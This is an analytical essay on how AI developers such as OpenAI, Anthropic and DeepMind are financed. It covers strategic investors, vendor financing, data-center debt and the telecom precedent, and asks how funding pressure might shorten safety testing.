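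Investors were less confident than a record sale suggests. Anthropic had sought a valuation of up to $2 trillion and settled for about $1.5 trillion. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, then climbed more than 40 percent from their low to a new high of $123.20 by early December. Judging the funding cycle by that share price alone would have led to opposite conclusions seven days apart. Landymore attributes the wider fall in AI stocks to anxiety about the industry's spending and regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices for them. Lower rents would help developers that still need to buy computing, but not those that already agreed to fixed prices.

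Private-market money has moved towards the largest funds. In the first nine months of 2026, American venture funds of $500 million or more were 6 percent of those that finished raising money, but they took 78 percent of the total. A start-up that needs billions of dollars therefore has few places to raise them, and what one or two big funds decide can matter a great deal to it. Such a company could face the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe even while total venture money is rising.

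OpenAI is a poor example of that risk because investors had reasons to hesitate about OpenAI in particular. Its revenue figures had changed, it was burning far more cash than forecast, and investors could instead buy shares in Anthropic, a listed rival with higher sales and much smaller operating losses. One investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. Better evidence of a downturn would be several developers with sound research and unchanged prospects failing to raise money at almost any price.

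## What strategic investors receive and what they can demand

A fund that hesitated over OpenAI's round in late 2026 had only the value of the shares to consider, but suppliers have other reasons to keep a developer going. Microsoft rents computers to OpenAI and Nvidia sells the chips inside them, so both can make money from OpenAI even while it loses money. Google went further with DeepMind and bought the whole company in 2014.

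The table gives the main terms of these relationships. The OpenAI terms come from press reports and from company announcements made between October 2025 and April 2026. The Anthropic terms come from its final prospectus and the contracts it filed.

| Backer and developer | Stake | What the backer gets besides shares | Formal control | Conditions on its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | Cloud sales, a share of OpenAI's revenue, use of its models until 2032 | Cannot appoint directors | None known on money already paid |
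| SoftBank in OpenAI | About 13% expected after its 2026 investment | A partnership in building data centers | Cannot appoint directors | Half of a $40 billion round depended on a new corporate form |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion promised | Another $100 billion of cloud sales over eight years | Cannot appoint directors | $35 billion depends on conditions |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion promised | Chip sales | Cannot appoint directors | An earlier plan paid out as data centers opened |
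| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | At least $110 billion of cloud sales, fees on sales of Claude | No votes, except where the law requires them | Later funding depends on computing capacity |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion of cloud sales, fees on sales of Claude | No votes, except where the law requires them | Later funding can depend on revenue |
| Google in DeepMind | 100% | All its research and models | Complete | Google sets the budget |

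### What OpenAI's backers get

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. When OpenAI reorganised a year later, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

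Those services are now a large business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. OpenAI earned about the same amount from all its own customers that quarter. In the year to June, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft therefore has equally strong reasons to keep OpenAI in business and to want people to use OpenAI's models more.

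OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Under the October 2025 terms, those payments would have stopped once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That gave OpenAI a financial reason to build AGI sooner. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technical progress.

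Because Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models, OpenAI has at least once been unable to protect its own time for safety testing. In late 2022, Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint board, which examined risky releases. Microsoft denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it.

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised OpenAI $110 billion in February 2026. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion of its $50 billion at first and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. The press reported that these could include listing on the stock market or reaching AGI. If so, OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing may also have delayed the money, and a payment for reaching AGI would reward the speed that worries safety researchers.

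Nvidia had announced a larger plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI opened each gigawatt of data centers running on Nvidia's systems. Building more slowly would have delayed the investment, but the plan never became a binding contract. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is closer to an ordinary financial investor than the other two, but it set the most important condition, which concerned OpenAI's corporate form.

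### Why a supplier may accept losses but dislike delay

Suppose a cloud company owns 15 percent of a laboratory. The company makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of computing the laboratory buys and takes a 10 percent fee on half of the laboratory's sales. The laboratory is considering two safety measures. It could spend another $1 billion on safety research, including $600 million on the cloud company's computers, or it could test a new model for longer, which would reduce its sales by $2 billion and the computing it needs to serve customers by $700 million.

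| What the laboratory does | Cloud company's profit on computing | Its fees on sales | Its 15% share of the laboratory's lost profit | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends more on safety research | +$240 million | No change | −$150 million | +$90 million |
| Delays the model and pays only for computing it uses | −$280 million | −$100 million | −$180 million | −$560 million |
| Delays the model but has to pay for the computing anyway | No change | −$100 million | −$285 million | −$385 million |

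The cloud company gains from the safety research because it earns more from renting out the computers than it loses as a shareholder. A fund with the same stake would lose $150 million. But the cloud company loses more from the delay than the fund would, whichever contract the laboratory has signed.

Minimum payments make a supplier more patient when a laboratory delays a model, and the laboratory can use the idle computers for extra tests. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year to Google until July 2033 and $11 billion a year to Amazon until April 2036. If Anthropic held back a model for three months, both companies would still receive these payments in full, but Anthropic would have to make them while its sales were lower.

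Suppliers can also limit what they lose if a developer fails. In an internal document read by FTC staff, one cloud company noted that it could resell the computers it was building for its partner or use them itself. Because demand for computing was high at the time, this made a loss-making customer much less risky. It would offer less protection if many developers cut back at once.

A backer might also lose patience once it has a competitive model of its own, a reason unrelated to safety or money. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until it reached that point. These documents date from before October 2024, and the staff removed the names from most of them, so it is often impossible to tell which company wrote what.

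### Anthropic's partners and their missing votes

Amazon and Google had put about $51 billion into Anthropic by the time of its listing, including $10 billion of shares that Google bought alongside it. Their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some of Amazon's loans convert into shares at about $2.09 each (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026), so at the $83 offer price those shares were worth nearly 40 times what Amazon paid. Amazon could eventually own 23.6 percent of Anthropic by converting the rest, but it would first have to waive a 12 percent cap.

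Neither company can use these shares to vote out a director who delays a model, because the shares carry votes only where the law requires it. They generally become voting shares when an outsider buys them. Court documents reported by Data Center Dynamics in 2025 showed that Google had no seat on Anthropic's board, not even as an observer. Ordinary voting shares would not have given the two companies control either, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote and a trust chooses most of the directors.

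The contracts give strategic investors other kinds of influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets. If it missed one because it was still testing a model, Google might be entitled to withhold an instalment, so the arrangement rewards speed whatever Google thinks about safety. This could have mattered a good deal in early 2026, but after the listing no more than $10 billion of Google's promised money was still to come, and Anthropic expected to hold about 20 times as much in cash.

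Cash is less useful against a supplier that controls scarce computers. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners might put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon now backs both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google competes with both. When the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that losing Google would cause Anthropic "grievous harm", according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. The department later dropped the proposal.

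The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. These sales rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). They made up 48 percent in the first half of 2026 but about 44 percent over the first nine months, which implies a fall to about 40 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic says the arrangement lets its partners see its prices and commercial terms. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began its study, told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

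In at least one partnership the FTC staff examined, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the cloud company had it too. A rule like that would make it harder for the developer to try a model on a small group of its own customers first, unless the contract allowed it. The developer could still delay a release, and the rule could even slow a launch if the cloud company wasn't ready.

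Anthropic can turn to Google, Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers, which gives each of them less power over it. Google may not mind if Anthropic releases a model late, since Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses. But if a delay cut Anthropic's offer price by 10 percent, Google would lose about $15 billion on its shares in Anthropic, and Amazon would lose about $16 billion on the shares it already holds. Such swings can show up in Amazon's and Alphabet's quarterly results. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of the year.

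They could also sell their shares. Together they own more than three times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its listing, so even a rumor that one of them was leaving could lower the price. Selling quickly would hurt the seller most, so threatening to sell would be a poor way to pressure Anthropic into cutting a few weeks of testing. Neither company is known to have pressed Anthropic to shorten a safety test.

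### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran a nonprofit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft had no vote on the board and no right to be consulted or to overrule its decisions. The company heard the news shortly before the public did.

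Investors and executives spent the weekend asking the directors to take Altman back, but late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and OpenAI's former president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

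Microsoft had the computers and a license to OpenAI's technology. Moving to most other companies would have meant starting again without OpenAI's models. Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". FTC staff quote this remark when describing what cloud companies gain from these deals. By the following Wednesday, Altman had agreed to return with a mostly new board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

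Employees had their own financial reasons to want Altman back. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit much stronger, but the offer would have achieved little if most of them had supported the board.

The directors don't appear to have dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous release. Shear said they had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's review reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft would override a safety decision, but strong evidence that a backer with no vote can defeat a board if it can hire the staff and already has the technology. A board that wanted to delay a model might face the same threat, though employees would have less reason to leave over two months of extra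 testing than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

### Money that depended on a new corporate form

In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and set lower limits for later investors. The nonprofit would get the rest. By 2024, new investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Those who provided $6.6 billion that October could reportedly turn their investment into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

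In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, because of Microsoft's existing rights, and the two companies negotiated for months.

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, questioned the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. SoftBank stayed in the deal. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, which gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on their profits. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors, and the attorneys general obtained safety commitments.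 SoftBank then paid the rest of its investment.

SoftBank's condition concerned ownership and did not mention release speed, but a limit on profits can affect how much risk investors want. In the earlier venture fund example, the rushed plan had a one-in-five chance of multiplying the stake by 20, which was worth more on average than the careful plan's certain tripling. If returns were capped at 10 times the stake, the rushed plan would return only twice the stake on average, and the investor should prefer the careful plan. OpenAI's early cap of 100 times was too high to have that effect except in extreme cases. The lower caps on later investors could have mattered more, but the restructuring removed them.

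Investors did not get everything they might have wanted by attaching conditions to their money, since they accepted a company that a nonprofit still controlled. But $20 billion was more than OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025, and few companies could easily give up that much. The attorneys general could hold out for changes because they had legal authority over the nonprofit and did not need SoftBank's money.

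### DeepMind and the patience of a parent company

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind, a London laboratory with almost no revenue, and covered its losses for years. DeepMind's British accounts show it lost £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The 2019 loss was less than 2 percent of Alphabet's annual profit, so Alphabet could bear it much more easily than a venture fund.

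In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, of about £44 million. Its revenue came almost entirely from other Alphabet companies, which decided what to pay it, so the profit is little evidence of whether outsiders would have bought its work. During these years DeepMind's researchers worked on board games and protein structure prediction, and a separate team studied the long-term safety of AI. They did not have to raise money from new investors every 18 months or release a product to attract them. Alphabet's funding of DeepMind is the industry's best example of patient capital, and it lasted longer than most venture funds would have waited.

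DeepMind's founders also wanted protection from Google itself. They spent several years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google kept full control of the budget and could change the laboratory's purpose whenever it wanted.

It did so after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, within about ten weeks. In April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, to speed up work on the models that became Gemini. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI research papers for six months so that competitors could not use them. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military uses a condition of the sale to Google, but in February 2025 Google dropped its public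 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Alphabet changed DeepMind's work because it feared for its search engine, whose advertising had paid for DeepMind's losses. It was not short of money, with a profit of about $60 billion in 2022.

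## Debt, vendor financing and circular deals in AI infrastructure

Alphabet could write off the £1.1 billion DeepMind owed it because it owned the lab and wanted the research. Outside lenders and landlords expect payment on fixed dates, so a developer may still be short of time even if its shareholders are patient.

AI developers borrow some money themselves, but the companies that build and equip their data centers borrow much more. The builder repays its loan with the rent from the developer's lease, so the developer has to pay rent in time for the builder to meet the lender's deadlines. Tunguz (2026), in *Concrete, Silicon, & Leverage*, puts the borrowed share of a typical data center's funding at 70 percent or more.

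Debt can also make shareholders more willing to gamble, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in a 1976 paper. Suppose a laboratory must repay lenders $10 billion next year. If it tests its new model fully, it will certainly be worth $11 billion, and shareholders will keep $1 billion after the loan is repaid. If it rushes, it has an equal chance of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion. Rushing is worth $9 billion on average, so shareholders would reject it if the laboratory had no debt. With the debt, they keep $6 billion if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $3 billion, while lenders lose $8 billion if it fails.

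Lenders anticipate this and attach conditions to their loans, called covenants, such as a minimum amount of cash that the borrower must hold. But covenants protect repayment, and a model that endangers outsiders may not threaten repayment.

### Four ways to finance the same computers

A chip maker can buy shares in a developer that uses its chips. Nvidia, for example, has promised to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to installing about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems by 2030, according to *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia thinks the total could reach 16 gigawatts and generate about $600 billion in revenue for Nvidia. The $30 billion investment would cover only 5 percent of that, so OpenAI would have to get the rest from customers, other investors and lenders.

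A data center company can borrow against a contract with an AI developer. In July 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. The lenders advance the money as CoreWeave buys the equipment, and they charged four percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. OpenAI's payments should repay the loan over about five years. If CoreWeave defaults, the lenders can take the chips, but they rely mainly on OpenAI to keep paying.

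Oracle has borrowed far more to build data centers, many of them for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) describes fears in October that Oracle's debts and project delays could cause wider trouble in financial markets.

Investors can also set up a separate company to own the chips and lease them out. Valor Compute Infrastructure does this for Elon Musk's laboratory xAI. In January 2026, funds run by the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing that helped Valor Compute Infrastructure buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips. Nvidia also invested in the leasing company. The leasing company owes the debt, so xAI owes lease payments on the equipment rather than loan repayments. SpaceX bought xAI in February, which gave xAI a much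 richer parent, but a parent company isn't automatically liable for its subsidiary's lease payments.

Meta uses a similar arrangement for buildings. It rents a campus in Louisiana from a separate company and guarantees what the buildings will be worth when the lease ends. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *How to Read an AI Headline* that Meta could owe both rent and a payment under the guarantee on the same buildings. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thinks it probably won't have to pay.

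Finally, a supplier can guarantee part of the cost. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy will build and own and OpenAI has leased for 20 years. In July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia might also finance $350 billion of chips, and that critics called the plan circular. The signed deal was much smaller and limited the guarantee to $105 billion.

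Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price, then try to sell the buildings. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay.

In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the part of the campus it has guaranteed. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, treats this trade as central to the deal. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and it expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment for each generation of chips on the site. For every $10 it invested in SB Energy, Nvidia is guaranteeing up to $700 and hoping to sell at least $1,000 of equipment.

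The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts and shrinks over 20 years. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the planned campus. Nvidia therefore probably has little to pay before then. Jensen Huang, who agreed to the deal as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November, but the deal still binds the company.

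Google has made a similar promise for data centers that Anthropic leases in Kentucky. In *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, Brinsa (2026) argues that such support resembles insurance only "until AI revenue runs late", because the guarantor can also secure rights to the computers. If Anthropic fell behind on rent, Google, a competitor, might end up with its computing power.

### Following $10 from Nvidia

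In a circular deal, a supplier invests money in a customer, and that money comes back to the supplier as purchases. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 for OpenAI shares, and OpenAI spends it on the first year's rent under a five-year contract with a cloud company. Because it has that contract, the cloud company can borrow $30 at 10 percent interest, which it spends on Nvidia chips. It repays the loan in five equal installments and spends $1.50 a year on running costs. The chips cost Nvidia a quarter of their price, roughly in line with its recent profit margins. The sums are hypothetical, but CoreWeave's loan works in much the same way.

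| | Cash in the first year | What it records | What it has at stake after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Pays $10 for shares, receives $30 for chips | $30 of revenue, $22.50 of gross profit | $10 of OpenAI shares |
| OpenAI | Receives $10, pays $10 in rent | $10 of costs | $40 of rent still to pay |
| Cloud company | Borrows $30 for chips, receives $10 in rent, pays $7.91 to lenders and $1.50 in running costs | $10 of revenue | $25.09 of debt |
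| Lenders | Lend $30, receive $7.91 | $3 of interest | $25.09 still to collect |

Nvidia invested $10 and sold $30 of chips because lenders financed the purchase. The revenue is real, since Nvidia delivered the chips and received cash for them. But no ChatGPT customer has paid anything yet, so Nvidia's $30 in sales is not evidence of public demand for AI.

If OpenAI's sales disappoint, it has to find the second year's $10 somewhere else, perhaps by selling more shares or cutting other spending. If OpenAI stops paying, the cloud company can't repay its loans, and the lenders take the chips. If the chips now sell for $15, the lenders lose about $10, and the cloud company's owners lose their business.

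If OpenAI fails completely, Nvidia loses its $10 investment but is still $12.50 ahead, because it has already made $22.50 on the chips. If it had also guaranteed the loan, it would have to cover the lenders' loss and would end up only about $2.40 ahead. It would also sell fewer new chips, because customers could buy the used ones at half price.

A guarantee therefore gives the supplier a stronger reason to help a struggling developer, much as the Hungarian government kept open the factories Kornai studied. Nvidia might lend OpenAI more money or accept later payments for chips. That would protect the developer's safety team from a bad year, but it would also serve Nvidia's interest in keeping the developer buying chips.

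### How fixed payments shorten a delay

Two hypothetical laboratories each have $12 billion in cash and a new model almost ready. Each takes in $5 billion a quarter and spends $6 billion. They expect sales of $9 billion a quarter once the model is out, but they will need another $3 billion of computing to serve the extra customers. One will rent that computing when it needs it, while the other has signed a lease that starts on the planned release date. Each has a loan that requires it to hold at least $5 billion in cash.

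A safety test then goes badly and both laboratories postpone the release.

| | Rents more computers when needed | Lease starts on the planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per quarter during the delay | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Costs per quarter during the delay | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Cash used per quarter | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Cash left after six months | $10 billion | $4 billion |
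| Longest delay before cash falls to $5 billion | 21 months | About 5 months |

The laboratory with the lease would break its covenant after about five months, long before it ran out of cash. The lender could then demand early repayment. It might agree to wait, since it could lose more money by pushing the laboratory into bankruptcy than by waiting a few months. But it would probably ask for something in return, such as higher interest or a firm release date.

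Ending safety research would again do little to help. If the laboratory with the lease spends $300 million a quarter on that research, ending it would gain about 13 days, so managers would be more tempted to shorten the tests.

Developers also sign these contracts long before they know whether a model will pass its tests. A developer that wants to be able to postpone a model can commit to less capacity and pay the higher short-term price when it needs more, so part of that extra cost is a cost of safety.

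Nvidia would pay under its Ohio guarantee only after OpenAI had defaulted or become insolvent, so the guarantee would not help OpenAI through a delay. It may help SB Energy borrow, which could lower OpenAI's rent, but it doesn't let OpenAI pay that rent later.

### How much borrowing, and what central banks fear

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first close study of how companies are paying for AI data centers. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial American companies, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier.

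According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), even this leaves out some private deals. The article also reports a rival estimate and a figure from the Bank of England. The totals in the table overlap, so adding them would count some debts twice.

| What the figure measures | Amount | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
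| New AI-related debt in 2026, by another method | $599 billion | Estimate reported by EconoTimes |
| Public debt for advanced computing not yet repaid | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Debt of seven large technology companies by the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion | Michael Barr, Federal Reserve governor |
| The same companies' future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
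| Largest cloud companies' potential exposure, including debt | Just over $4 trillion | Bank of England |
| Data center debt likely over the next five years | $4 trillion | Tunguz |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt their $3 trillion total from company filings and found that guarantees for weaker companies made up only about 4 percent of it. Nvidia made its Ohio promise after the date of those filings, and including it would raise the share to about 7 percent. Most of the rest is the seven companies' own leases and orders, such as Microsoft's $329 billion of leases that have not started. The Fed also adds up payments due over many years without discounting them, so it warns against comparing them directly with ordinary debt.

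The richest companies have only recently needed to borrow on this scale. In the quarter to September, Amazon generated $42.4 billion in cash from its operations but spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion in the week to 5 November. The Straits Times reports that lenders have begun to demand higher returns from large technology companies.

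Barr warned in a speech on 16 November that complicated financing can worsen a market downturn, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". He added that the companies' off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers and related borrowers, including utilities. In the autumn the Fed asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms what could threaten the financial system, and 87 percent mentioned AI, up from 50 percent in May. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* adds that the risks go beyond overpriced shares and could include lasting changes to the financial system.

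All these warnings are about the financial system, and none of the officials was asking whether a developer under pressure would shorten its safety tests. But if lenders all cut back at once, a developer might have to pay more for its next data center just as its shareholders became less willing to fund it.

The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices, which matter to lenders because chips are often their collateral. If the chips in the earlier example sold for $10 instead of $15, the lenders' loss would rise from about $10 to $15. Lower rental prices also make it harder for a landlord to find another tenant at the old rent.

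### The defence of these deals

Borrowing can leave a developer with more money for safety, at least at first. A developer that buys a $10 billion data center has $10 billion less for everything else. If it instead rents the building for 20 years from an owner who wants a 10 percent return, it pays about $1.17 billion a year. After one year it still has $8.8 billion more than if it had bought the building. It could use that money to get through a long delay, if it doesn't spend it on another data center.

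Nvidia justifies its role in Ohio by saying that some leading laboratories need computing capacity sooner than their own finances and credit records allow, so lenders want support from a stronger company. It also argues that a 20-year lease suits the site because the land, power connections and buildings can serve several generations of chips, and another tenant could install newer equipment if OpenAI left.

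This is a good defence of long leases on buildings. It is weaker for chips, which can lose much of their value within a few years as newer ones come out. Long leases also don't reduce the mismatch Kahn described between a developer's fixed bills and customers who can leave at any time.

These deals also spread losses among more investors. In the earlier example, a single bank that made the $30 loan would have lost $10, while a hundred insurers and pension funds sharing the loan could each lose 10 cents. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of data center debt. Spreading losses works well if one developer fails for its own reasons, but less well if demand for AI falls everywhere, because the same investors may hold debt from many data centers.

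### The telecom suppliers that lent to their customers

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent heavily to the new companies that bought it. By 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. In 1998 Lucent had agreed to provide up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, a wireless company with growing debts.

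When investors stopped funding the new telephone companies, many could neither repay their suppliers nor buy more equipment, so Lucent lost money on its loans and lost customers at the same time. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Lucent's revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002, although part of the fall came from businesses it had spun off.

Nvidia's promises are large even by that standard. Its Ohio guarantee alone equals almost half of its revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, though its sales have grown since then. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the Fed's observation that companies may soon be investing in data centers faster than they invested in telecoms in the 1990s. The Fed also described chip makers guaranteeing the resale value of chips and investing in the companies that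 buy them, which it called "circular financing".

But Lucent lent its customers money, whereas Nvidia may never have to pay anything under its guarantee in Ohio. Many of the new telephone companies had little revenue. Winstar's was less than $1 billion a year, while OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year in November. The biggest builders of AI data centers are established companies whose profits paid for most of their construction until this year.

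The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because unused AI chips would not hold their value nearly as long as unused fiber-optic cable did. After the crash, less than 5 percent of the cable that American companies had laid was in use, but the rest became useful years later as internet traffic grew. If demand fell for three years and then recovered, new tenants might take the Ohio buildings, but lenders who had taken the chips inside could be left with equipment that few developers still wanted.

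Lucent also cut research at Bell Labs as its customers failed. A supplier in that position would have little money to help an AI developer through a long safety delay, and it would probably get into financial trouble in the same downturn that reduced the developer's sales.

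## Whether listed companies invest less for the long term

Lucent cut research when its customers failed, but a private company that lost as much revenue might have done the same. Economists compare listed companies with private ones to find out whether a stock market listing makes such cuts more likely. This is difficult because private American companies rarely publish accounts, and because companies choose whether to list. The studies measure spending on buildings, machines and research, or the number of patents companies obtain, and none of them measures AI safety work.

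### Similar companies with different owners

The most detailed evidence that listed companies invest less comes from Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2014). They used a database of anonymous accounts that accounting firms supplied for their unlisted clients. They paired each listed company with the private company in its industry that was closest in size, and followed the pairs from 2002 to 2011. On average, private companies spent 6.8 percent of their total assets a year on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, compared with 3.7 percent at listed companies.

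Private owners might have been spending too much, so the economists also looked at how companies responded to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, investment rose by about 1.2 percent of assets at private companies and only 0.3 percent at listed ones.

In Stein's model, managers cut investment more when share prices react more strongly to this year's profit. Asker and his colleagues estimated the strength of that reaction in each industry. In industries where share prices did not react to earnings news, listed and private companies adjusted their investment to sales growth about equally. Where prices reacted more, listed companies adjusted their investment less, while private companies behaved the same as in other industries. This is the study's best evidence for short-termism, because the rival explanations, lazy managers and heavy regulation, should hold back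 listed companies in every industry.

*Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and Ljungqvist, summarises an earlier version of the study. That version used about 300,000 sets of annual accounts and the final one used more than 400,000, but both found that private companies invested nearly twice as much as listed ones. The matching discarded most of those accounts and left 2,595 listed and 1,476 private companies. The averages depend heavily on a minority of companies that made large investments, and the gap disappeared in 2009 and 2011.

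Companies that list may already have been more short-sighted than those that stay private. To check this, the economists examined 90 companies that listed only so that their existing owners could sell shares. These companies raised no new money, so the main change was in who owned them. Their combined spending on equipment and research fell after they listed. The economists do not claim that listing caused the fall, because owners choose when to sell.

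### Tax returns and gas wells

The private company database leaves out research spending, a serious gap for a question about AI, but American tax returns include it. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2018), in *Do publicly-traded firms invest myopically?*, compared the returns of listed and private companies with assets between $1 million and $1 billion, giving more weight to private companies that resembled listed ones in size and industry. Relative to their physical assets, listed companies invested 44 percentage points more than private ones, and research accounted for 33 of those points. Investment in buildings and other long-lived physical assets differed by only about one point.

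They also followed companies that listed between 2004 and 2014. After listing, the share of these companies' total investment that went to research rose by about 4 percentage points. A later version of the study, *The Long and the Short of It*, adds that this share fell when listed companies went private.

These results don't rule out short-termism, as a simple model in the 2018 draft shows. Suppose listing would add $30 million to a drug company's value by spreading the risk of its research across thousands of shareholders, but short-sighted decisions would take away $10 million. The company will list. Economists will then see a listed company that does a lot of research, even though it would do more if its shareholders were more patient. Feldman and her colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only the net effect.

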